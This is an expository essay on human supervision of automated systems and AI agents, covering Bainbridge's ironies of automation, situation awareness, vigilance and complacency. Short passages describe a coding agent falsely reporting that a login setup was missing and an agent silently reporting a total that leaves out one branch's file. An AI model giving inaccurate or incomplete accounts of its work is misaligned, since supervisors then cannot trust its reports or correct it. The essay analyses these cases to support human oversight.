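# Human operators and increasingly autonomous machines: responsibility, control and well-being at work

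## How operators became supervisors of machines

An operator is a person whose job is to run, supervise or assist a machine, and to step in when it fails. Operators of boilers, aircraft and chemical reactors once moved the controls themselves. Automation, in which a machine does all or part of a task that a person did or could do, has since taken over much of that work. The remaining operators spend more of their time watching and correcting machines. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together, have studied the consequences for more than forty years. People now supervise AI agents in office work in the same way. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that uses tools to carry out tasks of many steps, with little or no instruction between steps.

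### One job, from the thermometer to the control room

The chemical plant operator's job has gone through the whole change from manual control to supervision. Pitt's *Taking a Look Back at Control* reproduces an 1887 photograph of an operator at Nobel's explosives factory in Ardeer, Scotland, sitting in front of a reactor that made nitroglycerine. The reaction gives off heat, so he watched a thermometer and adjusted the flow of cooling water. His stool had only one leg, so if he dozed off, the fall would wake him.

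That man did everything a control system does. He measured the temperature, compared it with the temperature he wanted, and moved a valve to reduce the difference. Engineers call this cycle a feedback loop, and they had already built machines that could run simple ones. In 1880 a waterworks engineer named William Fisher spent more than 24 hours adjusting valves by hand to keep the water pressure steady during a major fire, and afterwards invented a governor to do it. By 1940 plants could buy compressed-air controllers that adjusted a valve according to the size of the error, how long it had lasted and how fast it was changing. The operator now chose the setpoint (the value the controller should hold), tuned the controller and watched the charts. According to Control Global's *The Evolution of the Process Control Engineer*, new hires often started as "chart changers", who went along the panel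 every shift replacing paper and refilling pens.

Computers then began to choose the setpoints. In the second part of his history, Pitt describes the first computer sold for process control, which went fully online at a refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, in March 1959. It adjusted 19 parameters every hour and raised the conversion of propylene to gasoline from 80% to 91%. The first such computers acted on separate controllers, so a plant could keep running with the computer off, but it still needed the controllers. In 1951 government officials in Asia had asked the American designers of a refinery to take out most of the automatic controls, so that thousands of people could have jobs reading gauges and turning valves. The officials said they would accept lower performance and quality, but the designers studied the request and replied that it was impossible.

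AI is now taking over some of the work that earlier automation left to operators. Yokogawa (2023), a Japanese maker of control systems, announced that a chemical plant had adopted its AI controller. The company said that highly experienced operators in the industry still had to intervene in many areas. Two years later, Yokogawa put several AI agents in charge of removing acid gas at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Cook (2025) reported less manual intervention and 10 to 15% lower use of steam and of amine, the chemical that absorbs the gas. Less intervention is good for the plant, but its effect on operators depends on what the rest of their job consists of.

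### What the supervisor still does

Supervisory control usually means setting goals for an automated system, watching it and intervening, instead of controlling it by hand. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, traced the term to an analogy with a boss and staff. The boss gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In the strict sense, the computer closes the feedback loop itself and acts on new information with only blanket authorization from the supervisor.

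Sheridan and Hennessy described the work as a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. Sheridan's essay *Automation* adds diagnosis as a separate task. A plant operator, for example, might decide on a production rate, enter the setpoints and watch the readings. If a temperature drifts, the operator works out whether the cause is the process, the sensor or the controller, and if necessary takes over the valve or shuts the unit down. Sheridan and Hennessy marked monitoring as relevant throughout, during start-up and shutdown, normal running, faults and maintenance.

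In the nuclear plants of the time, automatic systems inserted control rods and injected coolant in extreme emergencies, while people handled the follow-up and managed milder failures entirely. One reason engineers kept human operators was that they believed people coped far better than computers with non-routine situations, partly because nobody could write down the equations and criteria for such situations.

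The word "autonomy" can be confusing here because it refers to two things that can vary independently. Machine autonomy is how far a machine chooses and carries out actions without a person's input. Job autonomy is how far workers decide what they do, how and when. A warehouse worker who follows a simple scheduling program minute by minute has almost no job autonomy, though the program has very little machine autonomy. A plant operator whose controllers need no attention for hours may be free to organize the shift or may have to sit and watch a screen, depending on what management decides.

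### Fixed automation and AI agents

A compressed-air controller applies one rule to one measurement. It can fail in only a limited number of ways, which an experienced operator learns. AI agents are harder to characterise, and *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no widely accepted definition of the term. OpenAI emphasises that agents accomplish tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic emphasises that the model directs its own process and tool use. Both definitions centre on machine autonomy. The vagueness has practical effects. Lassiter and Bent cite a study in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent.

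Unlike fixed automation, agents meet situations nobody scripted. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers build agents to work flexibly, without step-by-step instructions, and so cannot list every possible sequence of actions or failure beforehand. Testing before release therefore leaves gaps, and somebody has to judge the agent's actions while it is running. Industrial AI shares this feature to a lesser degree. Yokogawa (2025) defines "autonomous control AI" partly by its ability to handle, to a certain extent, situations it has not met before.

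*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) includes a recorded session that illustrates the resulting errors. A coding agent working on a software library tried to open a script at the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. Later it reported that the setup for logging in to npm, a service that distributes software packages, was missing, although it had already inspected source code that contained the setup. The failed attempt to open the script is easy to spot because the computer returns an error. The false report looks like any other line of a progress report, so a supervisor who has not read the source code has no reason to doubt it.

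Even specialists find such errors difficult to predict. Endsley (2023) explains in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* that a system that has learned from data contains no distinct rules a person could inspect, and that its developers often do not know which features of a situation it relies on. If the system goes on learning or receives updates, its supervisor's knowledge of it becomes outdated. Endsley also held that AI was still not very intelligent and coped poorly with novel problems. Much of that part of the paper no longer holds after the progress made since 2023, but the point about inspection does not depend on that claim. Older automation could also be hard to predict, though much less so. Endsley cites a long line of work on pilots and others whom conventional automation took by surprise in rare conditions.

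### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of what automation does to the operator's job is a five-page paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. It appeared four years after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Strauch, in a retrospective also titled *Ironies of Automation*, recalls that the finding of operator error there led managers, designers and regulators to call for removing human operators from such systems. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why automating more of the work could make the human part of it harder. Her argument runs roughly like this:

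1. Designers tend to see operators as unreliable and inefficient, and automate whatever they can.
2. They leave people the tasks they cannot think how to automate. These form an arbitrary collection, mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when something goes wrong.
3. Taking over requires manual skill, knowledge of how the process behaves and an up-to-date picture of its state. An emergency requires more skill than normal running, because the process is already misbehaving.
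4. People acquire and keep these things by controlling the process themselves, which the automated job no longer lets them do.
5. Watching requires sustained attention, and even a highly motivated person cannot keep that up for more than about half an hour when very little happens.
6. If the computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, the person cannot check in real time that it is deciding correctly.

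The conclusion is that automation gives operators a task which only someone still controlling the process by hand could do well.

The description of designers' attitudes is a historical generalization, and the claim that operators get the leftover tasks follows from it almost by definition, provided any tasks are left over. The claims about skill and attention are empirical, and the argument depends mostly on them. Bainbridge had evidence for some of them. Studies showed that experienced operators bring a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while beginners make it swing back and forth around the target. She also claimed that an expert who only watches becomes a beginner again, but for manual skill she cited no study of this. She observed that manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was currently doing. Someone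 who must suddenly take over from a computer has no such time to prepare. This is one source of what researchers now call the out-of-the-loop problem, the poorer ability of a person who has been supervising automation to notice its failure and take over. Strauch cites direct support from an experiment by Wickens and Kessel, in which people who controlled a system by hand detected failures better than people who monitored an automated one.

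The half-hour limit comes from laboratory studies of vigilance, where conditions differ somewhat from those in a control room with many displays and colleagues. Bainbridge inferred that automatic alarms must detect problems instead, which leaves open who would notice if the alarms failed.

Her claim that checking the computer is "an impossible task" is more a matter of logic, and seems the most open to objection. People can often judge a result without following how a machine reached it. A programmer, for example, can test code that somebody else wrote. Bainbridge accepted that operators could still decide whether the computer's decisions were "acceptable", though she doubted that they would have good grounds for doing so where human judgement was inadequate in the first place. Mitchell and colleagues are also wary of relying on tests, and list the assumption that code is correct because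 it passes its tests among the shortcuts developers take when overseeing agents.

These problems are not a case against automation. Bainbridge reported a simulator study in which people did better with an autopilot than without one in a complex cockpit, though worse with it on a single simple control task. She recommended automatic shutdown for plants that can stop simply and cheaply. The problem is serious for processes that must keep running, such as flying an aircraft. It also grows as systems become more reliable, because operators who rarely deal with alarms get less practice. The most successful systems may therefore need the most spending on training. If that is right, people who supervise AI agents will get less practice as the agents make fewer mistakes.

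Bainbridge also worried about the job itself. She described monitoring without the skill to take over as "very boring but very responsible", and knew of one plant where operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. One plant is weak evidence, but it suggests some operators wanted to run the process themselves again.

### Three places where people supervise machines

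The longest record of people supervising machines comes from flight decks and control rooms, where the operators are professionals with training, procedures and colleagues. Endsley cites a count of 26 accidents among major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding what the automation was doing. The count shows that the problem is real, but not that automation made flying more dangerous, because it leaves out the accidents that automation prevented.

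Automated vehicles put private drivers in a similar position, usually with far less training. Studies of these drivers are also relevant to test drivers and remote assistants, who are employed as operators. In a survey of Tesla drivers that Endsley reports, 46% believed that Autopilot improved their awareness of the situation, and 45% reported that they had become more complacent.

The newest supervisors of machines are workers who oversee AI agents, and most of the evidence about them comes from software development. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026, and reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Unlike a plant operator, a worker supervising an agent is often both the person who wants the task done and the only one checking it. How much they can check depends on the agent's design. *Levels of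 Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks agents by the user's role. A "collaborator" can take over at any point, an "approver" hears from the agent mainly when it fails or reaches a risky step, and an "observer" has activity logs and an emergency off switch.

Coding seems to be moving along that scale quickly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, and the company has stopped making step-by-step approval the default on most of its plans. Users may approve so many requests because they have stopped reading them, or because nearly all are harmless, and Anthropic acknowledges that most of them probably are. Experienced users have not stopped supervising altogether. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which they let the agent run for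 longer without approving each step but interrupted it more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* finds only a small rise in interruptions in the same data.

Sheridan's essay lists loss of control, abandonment of responsibility and loss of skill among the ways automation can alienate workers. The same concerns arise for pilots, drivers and programmers. When a machine acts and a person may intervene, they raise the questions of who controls what happens, who is responsible for the result, and what the job is like for that person.

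## Situation awareness and how supervisors lose it

Operators who may have to step in need to know what the machine is doing and what state the plant, aircraft or road is in. Human factors researchers call this knowledge situation awareness. The standard definition comes from Mica Endsley, whose work on AI the previous section discussed. She divided situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding what it means, and predicting how it will develop.

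### Perception, comprehension and projection

Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, give an example from a flight simulator. (This Endsley is Tristan Endsley, a different researcher.) Participants had to keep the fuel in two tanks within limits by switching eight pumps on and off. Perception means knowing whether a given pump is on. Comprehension means knowing whether the level in a tank is rising or falling. To work this out, participants have to combine the states of several pumps and know how they interact. Projection means knowing whether the tank will be below its lower limit within the next 30 seconds. Someone could read every pump correctly and still not realise that the tank is emptying.

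People gain situation awareness partly through attention, but one can occur without the other. A pilot can look straight at a pump light without taking it in, or know the pump's state without looking, having checked it a minute ago. A mental model is a person's lasting knowledge of how a system works, such as which pump feeds which tank. It helps people interpret what they see, but it does not include the system's current state. The plant operators Bainbridge described already had good mental models, and they came in early to gain situation awareness by getting a feel for the process.

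Mode awareness, a narrower concept, means knowing what the automation is doing or is set to do. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg. Its autopilot could descend either at a chosen angle or at a chosen rate, and pilots entered both with the same knob. The crew probably wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees, roughly 800 feet per minute at approach speed, but the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute. SA Technologies, Mica Endsley's company, lists the crash as a possible mode awareness error. The error can't be confirmed because neither pilot survived to explain which mode he thought he had chosen.

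### Measuring what operators know

The best-known test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The experimenter freezes a simulation at a moment the participant cannot predict, blanks the screens and asks questions about the situation, then checks the answers against the simulator's record. Smith and colleagues used a test of this kind with 31 people. Each flew a 24-minute simulation that stopped twelve times. At each stop they answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level of awareness, drawn at random from a bank of 91. They earned money for correct answers.

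A real flight cannot be paused, so Smith and colleagues also tried to estimate awareness from sensors that recorded brain activity, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and skin conductance. On data not used to fit the statistical model, the sensor readings accounted for about 36% of the variation in total scores, 26% in projection, 14% in perception and none in comprehension. A system that monitors operators and warns when their awareness drops would therefore be least reliable at detecting that they have misunderstood the situation.

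The other common method is to ask people how aware they were. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, has participants rate ten aspects of the task afterwards. The overall score is:

awareness = understanding + supply − demand

Here supply is the attention a person has available, and demand is the attention the situation requires because it is complex, unstable or changeable.

The two methods can disagree because people who have missed something usually do not know it, so they may rate their awareness highly and then fail the questions. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites a direct comparison from 1998, in which SAGAT captured the accuracy of people's knowledge while SART was closer to their confidence and their opinion of their own performance. SART's formula can also cause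 disagreement. If a task becomes easier, demand falls and the score rises, even if the person knows nothing more than before. The paper also cites a study of licensed control room operators in which ratings of demand and supply went together with ratings of workload, and only understanding was separate. For supervisors of automation, a SART score is therefore weak evidence on its own, because self-rating is the method least able to identify the most dangerous supervisors, those who feel well informed but are wrong.

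### How a supervisor falls out of the loop

The out-of-the-loop problem develops while automation is running normally and becomes apparent when it fails. The machine takes over the actions and leaves the operator to check displays, often more of them than before. It is hard to keep watching for rare events, and operators who have seen a machine work well for months tend to check it less, which researchers call complacency.

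Automation also changes the feedback that operators receive. Pilots flying by hand feel an engine weaken because the aircraft pulls to one side. An autopilot corrects the pull, so they don't feel it. In February 1985 an engine failed on a China Airlines Boeing 747 over the Pacific, and the autopilot compensated until it no longer could. When the captain switched it off, the aircraft rolled over and fell more than 30,000 feet before the crew recovered. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) uses this near-crash as an example, though it gives the wrong airline and year.

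An operator who watches every display may still understand the process less well than one who controls it. Operators have to work out what the plant needs before they decide to open a valve, but they can read that the computer has opened it without working out why. If the automation then fails, they have to notice the failure, work out what state the process is in, choose a remedy and carry it out with whatever manual skill they still have. A delay at any stage leaves less time for the next.

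In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris tried to find out which part of this account mattered most. They had people make navigation decisions for a car journey with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends decisions by applying stored rules. Some participants decided everything themselves, some received advice or could veto the program's choices, and some left every decision to it. The expert system then failed, and everyone had to decide without it. People who had relied on full automation took longer to decide than those who had been deciding for themselves, and their situation awareness was lower. The loss was smaller for people who had kept some control.

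In this experiment, participants' perception of the information did not suffer, but their comprehension of what it meant did. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause. This is an inference from the pattern of results, but a reasonable one. If people had stopped looking, they should have done worse on perception too, and a single laboratory session is too short for anyone to lose much skill.

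Kaber and Endsley later tested ten ways of sharing a task between person and computer. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes that moved towards the centre of a screen. There were too many to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the automation failed three times at random and left the students in manual control for a minute. In the other two, Kaber and Endsley froze the screen three times to ask questions. Students eliminated the most boxes when they made the plans and the computer helped carry them out.

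That advantage disappeared when the automation failed. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reports that people recovered worse from failures when the computer had been carrying out actions for them, but that awareness was higher when the computer chose between the options. Whether automation lowers awareness therefore depends on which part of the work the machine takes over.

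Students moving boxes are very different from professional operators, but there is some evidence from professionals too. In *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, Willems and Heiney (2002) had 16 certified air traffic controllers handle simulated traffic. The controllers worked with paper strips describing each flight, with electronic strips that indicated conflicts, or with a tool that predicted conflicts and let them try out solutions. More automation lowered their awareness overall. The details are less clear, because one part of the summary reports the lowest awareness with limited automation, while another reports low awareness with full automation in heavy traffic.

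Experts also rated the controllers' work and, where they saw any difference, judged it to be better with more automation. This makes the problem harder to manage, because an organisation that looks only at daily results would see an improvement and would learn about the loss of awareness only if the tool failed.

### What drivers do with their freed attention

Automation that relieves people of work leaves them with spare attention, which they can use to watch more closely or to do something else. In *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*, de Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014) reviewed studies of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car in front while the driver steers, and of highly automated systems, which also steer. They found that the effect on awareness depends heavily on how drivers use their spare attention.

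In twelve of the studies, drivers did a task on a screen inside the car at their own pace. Compared with manual driving, they completed 12% more of these tasks with cruise control and 161% more in highly automated cars. The gap is so large because drivers using cruise control still have to steer, which requires them to look at the road and make a correction at least every three seconds.

Automation improved drivers' awareness when they had a reason to look around and reduced it when they had other things to do. In one study, twelve participants in a military vehicle spotted 47% of the objects along the route when it followed a convoy automatically, and 39% when they drove it themselves. In a simulator where experimenters gave drivers visual tasks, they noticed sheep and police cars at the roadside 63% of the time with automation and 77% without. The simulator comparison is based on six people,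 and de Winter and colleagues statistically pooled the results for workload and screen tasks but not for awareness, so the direction of these effects is more trustworthy than their size.

Drivers who were free to choose often did something other than watch the road. In one simulator study, they used a DVD player for about a third of the time in the highly automated car and under 3% of the time when driving manually. Most of the studies in the review used simulators, where a crash can't hurt anyone, but in one study with a real automated car on a test track, 8 of 30 people fell asleep even though the experimenters had warned them that its steering might fail.

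The out-of-the-loop problem therefore depends partly on how employers organise supervisors' work. The driving studies suggest that awareness would improve if employers gave supervisors a reason to keep looking, and decline if they filled supervisors' spare time with other duties.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. In its final report, published in 2012, the French accident investigation bureau (BEA) found that ice crystals had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, so the readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting, and the two other pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, slowed down and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle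 to hold it up. It hit the sea a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

The pilots perceived the first problem, and one remarked that they had lost the speeds. Soon afterwards a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. According to the BEA, the crew never identified the stall, and the pilot at the controls went on making mostly nose-up inputs, which kept the aircraft stalled. In Endsley's terms, comprehension failed, and projection failed with it. Perception may also have failed, but it cannot be determined from the cockpit recording whether the pilots heard the warning and dismissed it or were too overloaded to take it in.

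The BEA's more detailed findings explain why the stall was hard to recognise. The cockpit had no direct display of the angle at which the wings met the air. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then treated the angle readings as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed reading recovered and the warning came back. The flight director, a pair of bars that show pilots where to steer, disappeared and reappeared, and at times its commands would have encouraged them to keep the nose up. The pilots also had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed.

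The accident fits the out-of-the-loop account only in part. The crew noticed at once that the autopilot had disconnected, but then had trouble understanding the aircraft's condition. Surprise and lack of practice may have contributed as much as poor awareness to the first nose-up inputs. "Loss of situation awareness" is a fair description of what happened to the crew, but a manufacturer or airline trying to prevent a similar accident learns much more from the logic of the stall warning and the gap in training.

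### Whether the concept explains anything

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel raised this objection in general form in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004). They argued that terms such as situation awareness replace one label with another, whereas a scientific explanation would break the behaviour down into more specific and measurable parts. Investigators who infer a loss of awareness from pilots' wrong actions, and then explain those actions by the loss of awareness, are reasoning in a circle. Dekker and Hollnagel added that such concepts are hard to refute and that people apply them too widely.

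Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008. They held that situation awareness is distinct from performance and that researchers can measure it against the facts. For example, an operator can be right or wrong about whether a fuel tank is emptying, whatever the operator then does. An operator with poor awareness may perform well as long as the automation works, while a well-informed one may lack the skill to act. They also thought the concept useful for diagnosis, because a person who has not understood the situation needs a different remedy from one who has too much to do.

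This reply seems right for experiments. Endsley and Kiris measured awareness and decision speed separately and found that low awareness went with slow decisions. The reply is much weaker for accident investigations, where nobody paused the flight to question the crew and investigators have to infer awareness from what the crew said and did. Circular reasoning is a real danger there, and investigators can avoid it by asking, as the BEA did, what the displays, warnings and training would have led a crew to believe.

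Even if awareness can be measured separately, it is unclear how well it predicts performance. In *The Validity of Situation Awareness for Performance*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2021) combined 678 results from 77 papers, covering ten measures of awareness. The average correlation between awareness and performance was 0.26, so differences in measured awareness accounted for about 7% of the differences in performance. The plausible range for individual results was −0.15 to 0.60. Bakdash and colleagues concluded that improving awareness may not meaningfully improve performance, and that the major theories may need revision.

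Endsley's meta-analysis had found much stronger links between situation awareness and performance, but it selected statistically significant results, and Bakdash and other critics showed that this inflates the average. A newer meta-analysis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), covers 87 studies and describes the link as moderate. This partly agrees with Bakdash and colleagues, whose own averages were medium or lower.

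Awareness may still matter for supervisors even though its average link to performance is weak. The air traffic controllers had lower awareness but did no worse while their tools worked, whereas lower awareness hurt the performance of participants in the navigation experiment after the expert system failed. An average that mixes normal running with failures could easily hide such a pattern. But given the weak link, anyone who sells a display on the ground that it raises awareness scores should now also show that operators catch more failures with it.

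### Displays that show what the machine is doing

Designers can try to keep supervisors informed by showing what the machine is doing, why, and what it will do next. Researchers call this transparency. It could help with all three levels of awareness, and some of the evidence is encouraging. De Winter and colleagues cite an on-road study and a simulator study in which a continuous display of what the cruise control was doing showed potential to improve drivers' awareness. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir as evidence that well-designed interfaces can improve awareness without increasing workload.

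But a display takes attention away from something else. As automation increased in Willems and Heiney's study, the controllers who handled flight data looked more at the new tool and less at the radar. A display can also pass on the machine's mistakes, as the flight director did on Air France 447, and operators can then be worse off for seeing exactly what the automation recommends.

Wang and colleagues' October 2026 study tested a different kind of display, a vest that vibrates. Eighteen people at Cranfield University in England monitored a simulated self-driving car or drone while up to three other vehicles converged on it. The position of the vibration indicated where each one was coming from. Participants watched screens, wore the vest with the screens switched off, or had both. They then rated their awareness with SART, with these average results:

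| | Screens only | Vest only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |

Workload ratings barely changed between the three displays. Wang and colleagues conclude that vibration alone is enough for awareness of hazards, which is striking because these participants could see nothing. The claim may be partly true, since the vest gave them the positions directly, while with the screens they had to search four camera views.

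But the ratings cannot establish it. After every trial, participants also reported how many hazards there were, where they were and in what order they came. Wang and colleagues do not report how accurate those answers were, and base their conclusions on the ratings. In the drone trials, the separate ratings imply that about three fifths of the vest's advantage over the screens came from lower demand and only about a third from better understanding, so participants may just have found the vest easier. Only the combination of vest and screens produced a statistically significant improvement in understanding over screens alone.

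The simulation also had a record of every hazard's position. On a real road, a vest can only signal what the vehicle's sensors have detected. If the sensors miss a hazard, a supervisor who relies on the vest cannot notice it, but one watching the cameras might.

### When the agent writes the report

Supervisors of AI agents are often much like a person wearing the vest with the screens off. A plant operator's gauges work even when the controller doesn't. Someone who gives an agent an hour's work may see only the summary it produces at the end, so even perception, the most basic level of awareness, depends on the machine they are supervising. Many also spend that hour on other work, like the drivers with the DVD player.

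Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, point out that agents also choose which sources to consult and so determine what information they work from. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, in which agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. A commander can question those options but will find it much harder to ask about a source that no agent consulted. Richard and colleagues argue that opacity, adaptation and delegation between agents erode the operator's mental model and leave less time to intervene. Their warning is well argued, but they reviewed testing practices and did not study operators at work, and nobody has yet measured how large the effect is.

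A report can also mislead by leaving something out. If an agent has to combine sales figures from twelve branches but cannot find one branch's file, it may add up the other eleven and report a total. Every statement in its report may be true, but the manager, not knowing that a file was missing, takes the total to be complete and plans next year's budget on it. The gap in the manager's perception has led to errors in comprehension and projection. Somebody could have checked the coding agent's false claim, described in the previous section, that a login setup was missing, but an omission gives the reader no claim to check.

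Supervisors can get around this by looking at sources other than the agent's report. The manager could count the input files or compare the total with last year's, and a programmer can read the log of the agent's actions. This takes time, and a supervisor who checked everything would lose much of the benefit of delegating. Requiring the agent to list what it could not do takes less time. But the list comes from the same agent, so somebody still has to compare it with the files and logs occasionally.

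## Why supervisors miss the machine's errors

Supervisors sometimes miss an error even though the gauges or logs in front of them show it. Three often confused problems can cause this. The vigilance decrement means that people detect fewer errors the longer they keep watch. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. Automation bias means following a machine's advice, or failing to act because it gave none, despite contrary evidence.

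A programmer who spends an afternoon reviewing an AI agent's code changes may miss the same bug for three different reasons. If the programmer reads every change but catches fewer mistakes at four o'clock than at one, that is a vigilance decrement. Skimming important changes because the agent has done well all week is complacency. Approving a change after seeing it fail a test, because the agent labelled it safe, is automation bias. A break would probably help only in the first case, where the programmer's attention has faded.

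### How detection fades during a watch

In the Second World War, British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, looking for German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to concentrate, yet they missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, and he reproduced the task in a laboratory with his Clock Test. As Shalev describes in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, participants watched a six-inch pointer that moved one step around a blank white face every second. Twelve times in 20 minutes it skipped a step, and they had to report each skip.

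In Mackworth's two-hour sessions, participants' accuracy at detecting signals fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly, according to the US National Research Council's chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Accuracy recovered completely after a half-hour break, and it improved sharply when participants received a telephone message after an hour encouraging them to try harder. Telling them to expect more signals while an aircraft was crossing a danger zone made no difference.

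*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) defines vigilance as the ability to monitor the environment and detect rare but critical events. It distinguishes vigilance from sustained attention, which requires continuous processing of many events. Driving through a city at rush hour takes sustained attention, while driving on an empty motorway takes vigilance. Automation often replaces work that needs sustained attention with work that needs vigilance.

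People who report fewer signals may have become worse at recognising them, or just more reluctant to report them. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by counting false alarms as well as correct detections, or hits. It assumes that every event makes an impression of some strength, and that the observer reports a signal when the impression exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions that signals and non-signals make, measured in standard deviations. If both kinds of impression follow bell curves of the same width, then:

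d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the bell curve. Suppose a factory inspector starts a shift by catching 84% of faulty parts and wrongly rejecting 16% of good ones, which gives a d′ of 2. By the end, the inspector catches 69% and wrongly rejects 7%. That also gives a d′ of 2, so the inspector can still tell good parts from faulty ones as well as before, but now wants stronger evidence before rejecting one. If wrong rejections had stayed at 16%, d′ would have fallen to 1.5.

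Researchers have argued for decades about whether the vigilance decrement, the decline in detecting signals over time, comes from a stricter criterion for reporting a signal or from lower sensitivity to it. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the dispute to 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory blamed a stricter criterion and Jane Mackworth and Taylor blamed lower sensitivity. Some early researchers thought sensitivity suffered more when events came quickly. Klein and Feltmate point to another possibility, that observers look away or daydream for a while. Observers report nothing during these lapses, so hits and false alarms both fall, and the data look like a mixture of a stricter criterion and lower sensitivity. Hemmerich and colleagues cite recent studies in which a stricter criterion and lapses of attention predicted the decrement, but sensitivity did not reliably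 predict it.

If that is right, part of the decrement may be a reasonable adjustment, because observers may learn during a watch how rare signals are and so demand stronger evidence before reporting one. In several experiments, people who had trained with frequent signals later did better than people who had trained with rare ones, however frequent the signals were in the test. A supervisor whose machine almost never errs has good reason to suspect the gauge when a reading looks odd. The supervisor will usually be right, but will be slower to recognize a real fault.

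The half-hour limit that Bainbridge relied on does not apply to every task. In experiments where people watched 6 to 36 sources at once for several hours, detection declined little or not at all. But participants missed signals throughout, so a steady detection rate over a shift does not prove that an operator is catching most of the errors.

### Checking less because the machine works

Mackworth's participants had only a pointer to watch and no automation to rely on. Complacency depends on what people have learned about a machine and on what else they have to do. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people used a flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They handled steering and fuel management by hand while an automated system monitored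 for malfunctions. They had to catch any malfunctions the system missed.

In one study, the automation caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, for some participants. For others, the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with constant automation were detecting its failures much less well than people with variable automation. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was.

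A vigilance decrement can't easily explain this, because both groups watched for equally long. It seems more likely that people attended to the manual tasks and neglected the automated one. The constant condition also included automation that was consistently poor, so complacency may not require an excellent record. Perhaps people stop checking a machine once its behaviour becomes predictable, and start again when its performance changes.

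The experiment shows less clearly whether participants were at fault. They had three tasks and limited attention, and showing that they checked too little requires a standard for how much they should have checked. Partly automated cars have such a standard, because the driver must watch the road all the time even though the car steers and controls its speed.

Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, combined 41 studies, with 1,482 participants, that compared partially automated driving with manual driving. Drivers looked away from the road more with the automation on, by about half a standard deviation, which researchers usually call a medium effect. The difference remained when Vasta and Biondi left out glances at the instrument panel, and they found no sign that unpublished studies had distorted it.

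The evidence is weaker that drivers using partial automation do more side tasks, such as using a phone. Overall the increase was small, at 0.28 standard deviations, and it came mostly from three simulator samples, where it was 0.76. On real roads it was 0.11, which could easily be chance, and there were signs of publication bias. De Winter and colleagues' finding that drivers in highly automated cars did far more tasks on a screen may therefore be a poor guide to partly automated cars on real roads. But the average may hide differences between drivers. In one of the road studies, drivers with experience of partial automation did more side tasks when it was on, although the group as a whole did not.

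Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers look around because supervising the car leaves them with too little to do. But they also found that mental workload was about the same in both kinds of driving, which fits poorly with this explanation. Drivers may look away simply because the car no longer drifts out of its lane when they do. Glances also measure only checking, not how many failures the drivers would have missed.

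### Following the machine against the evidence

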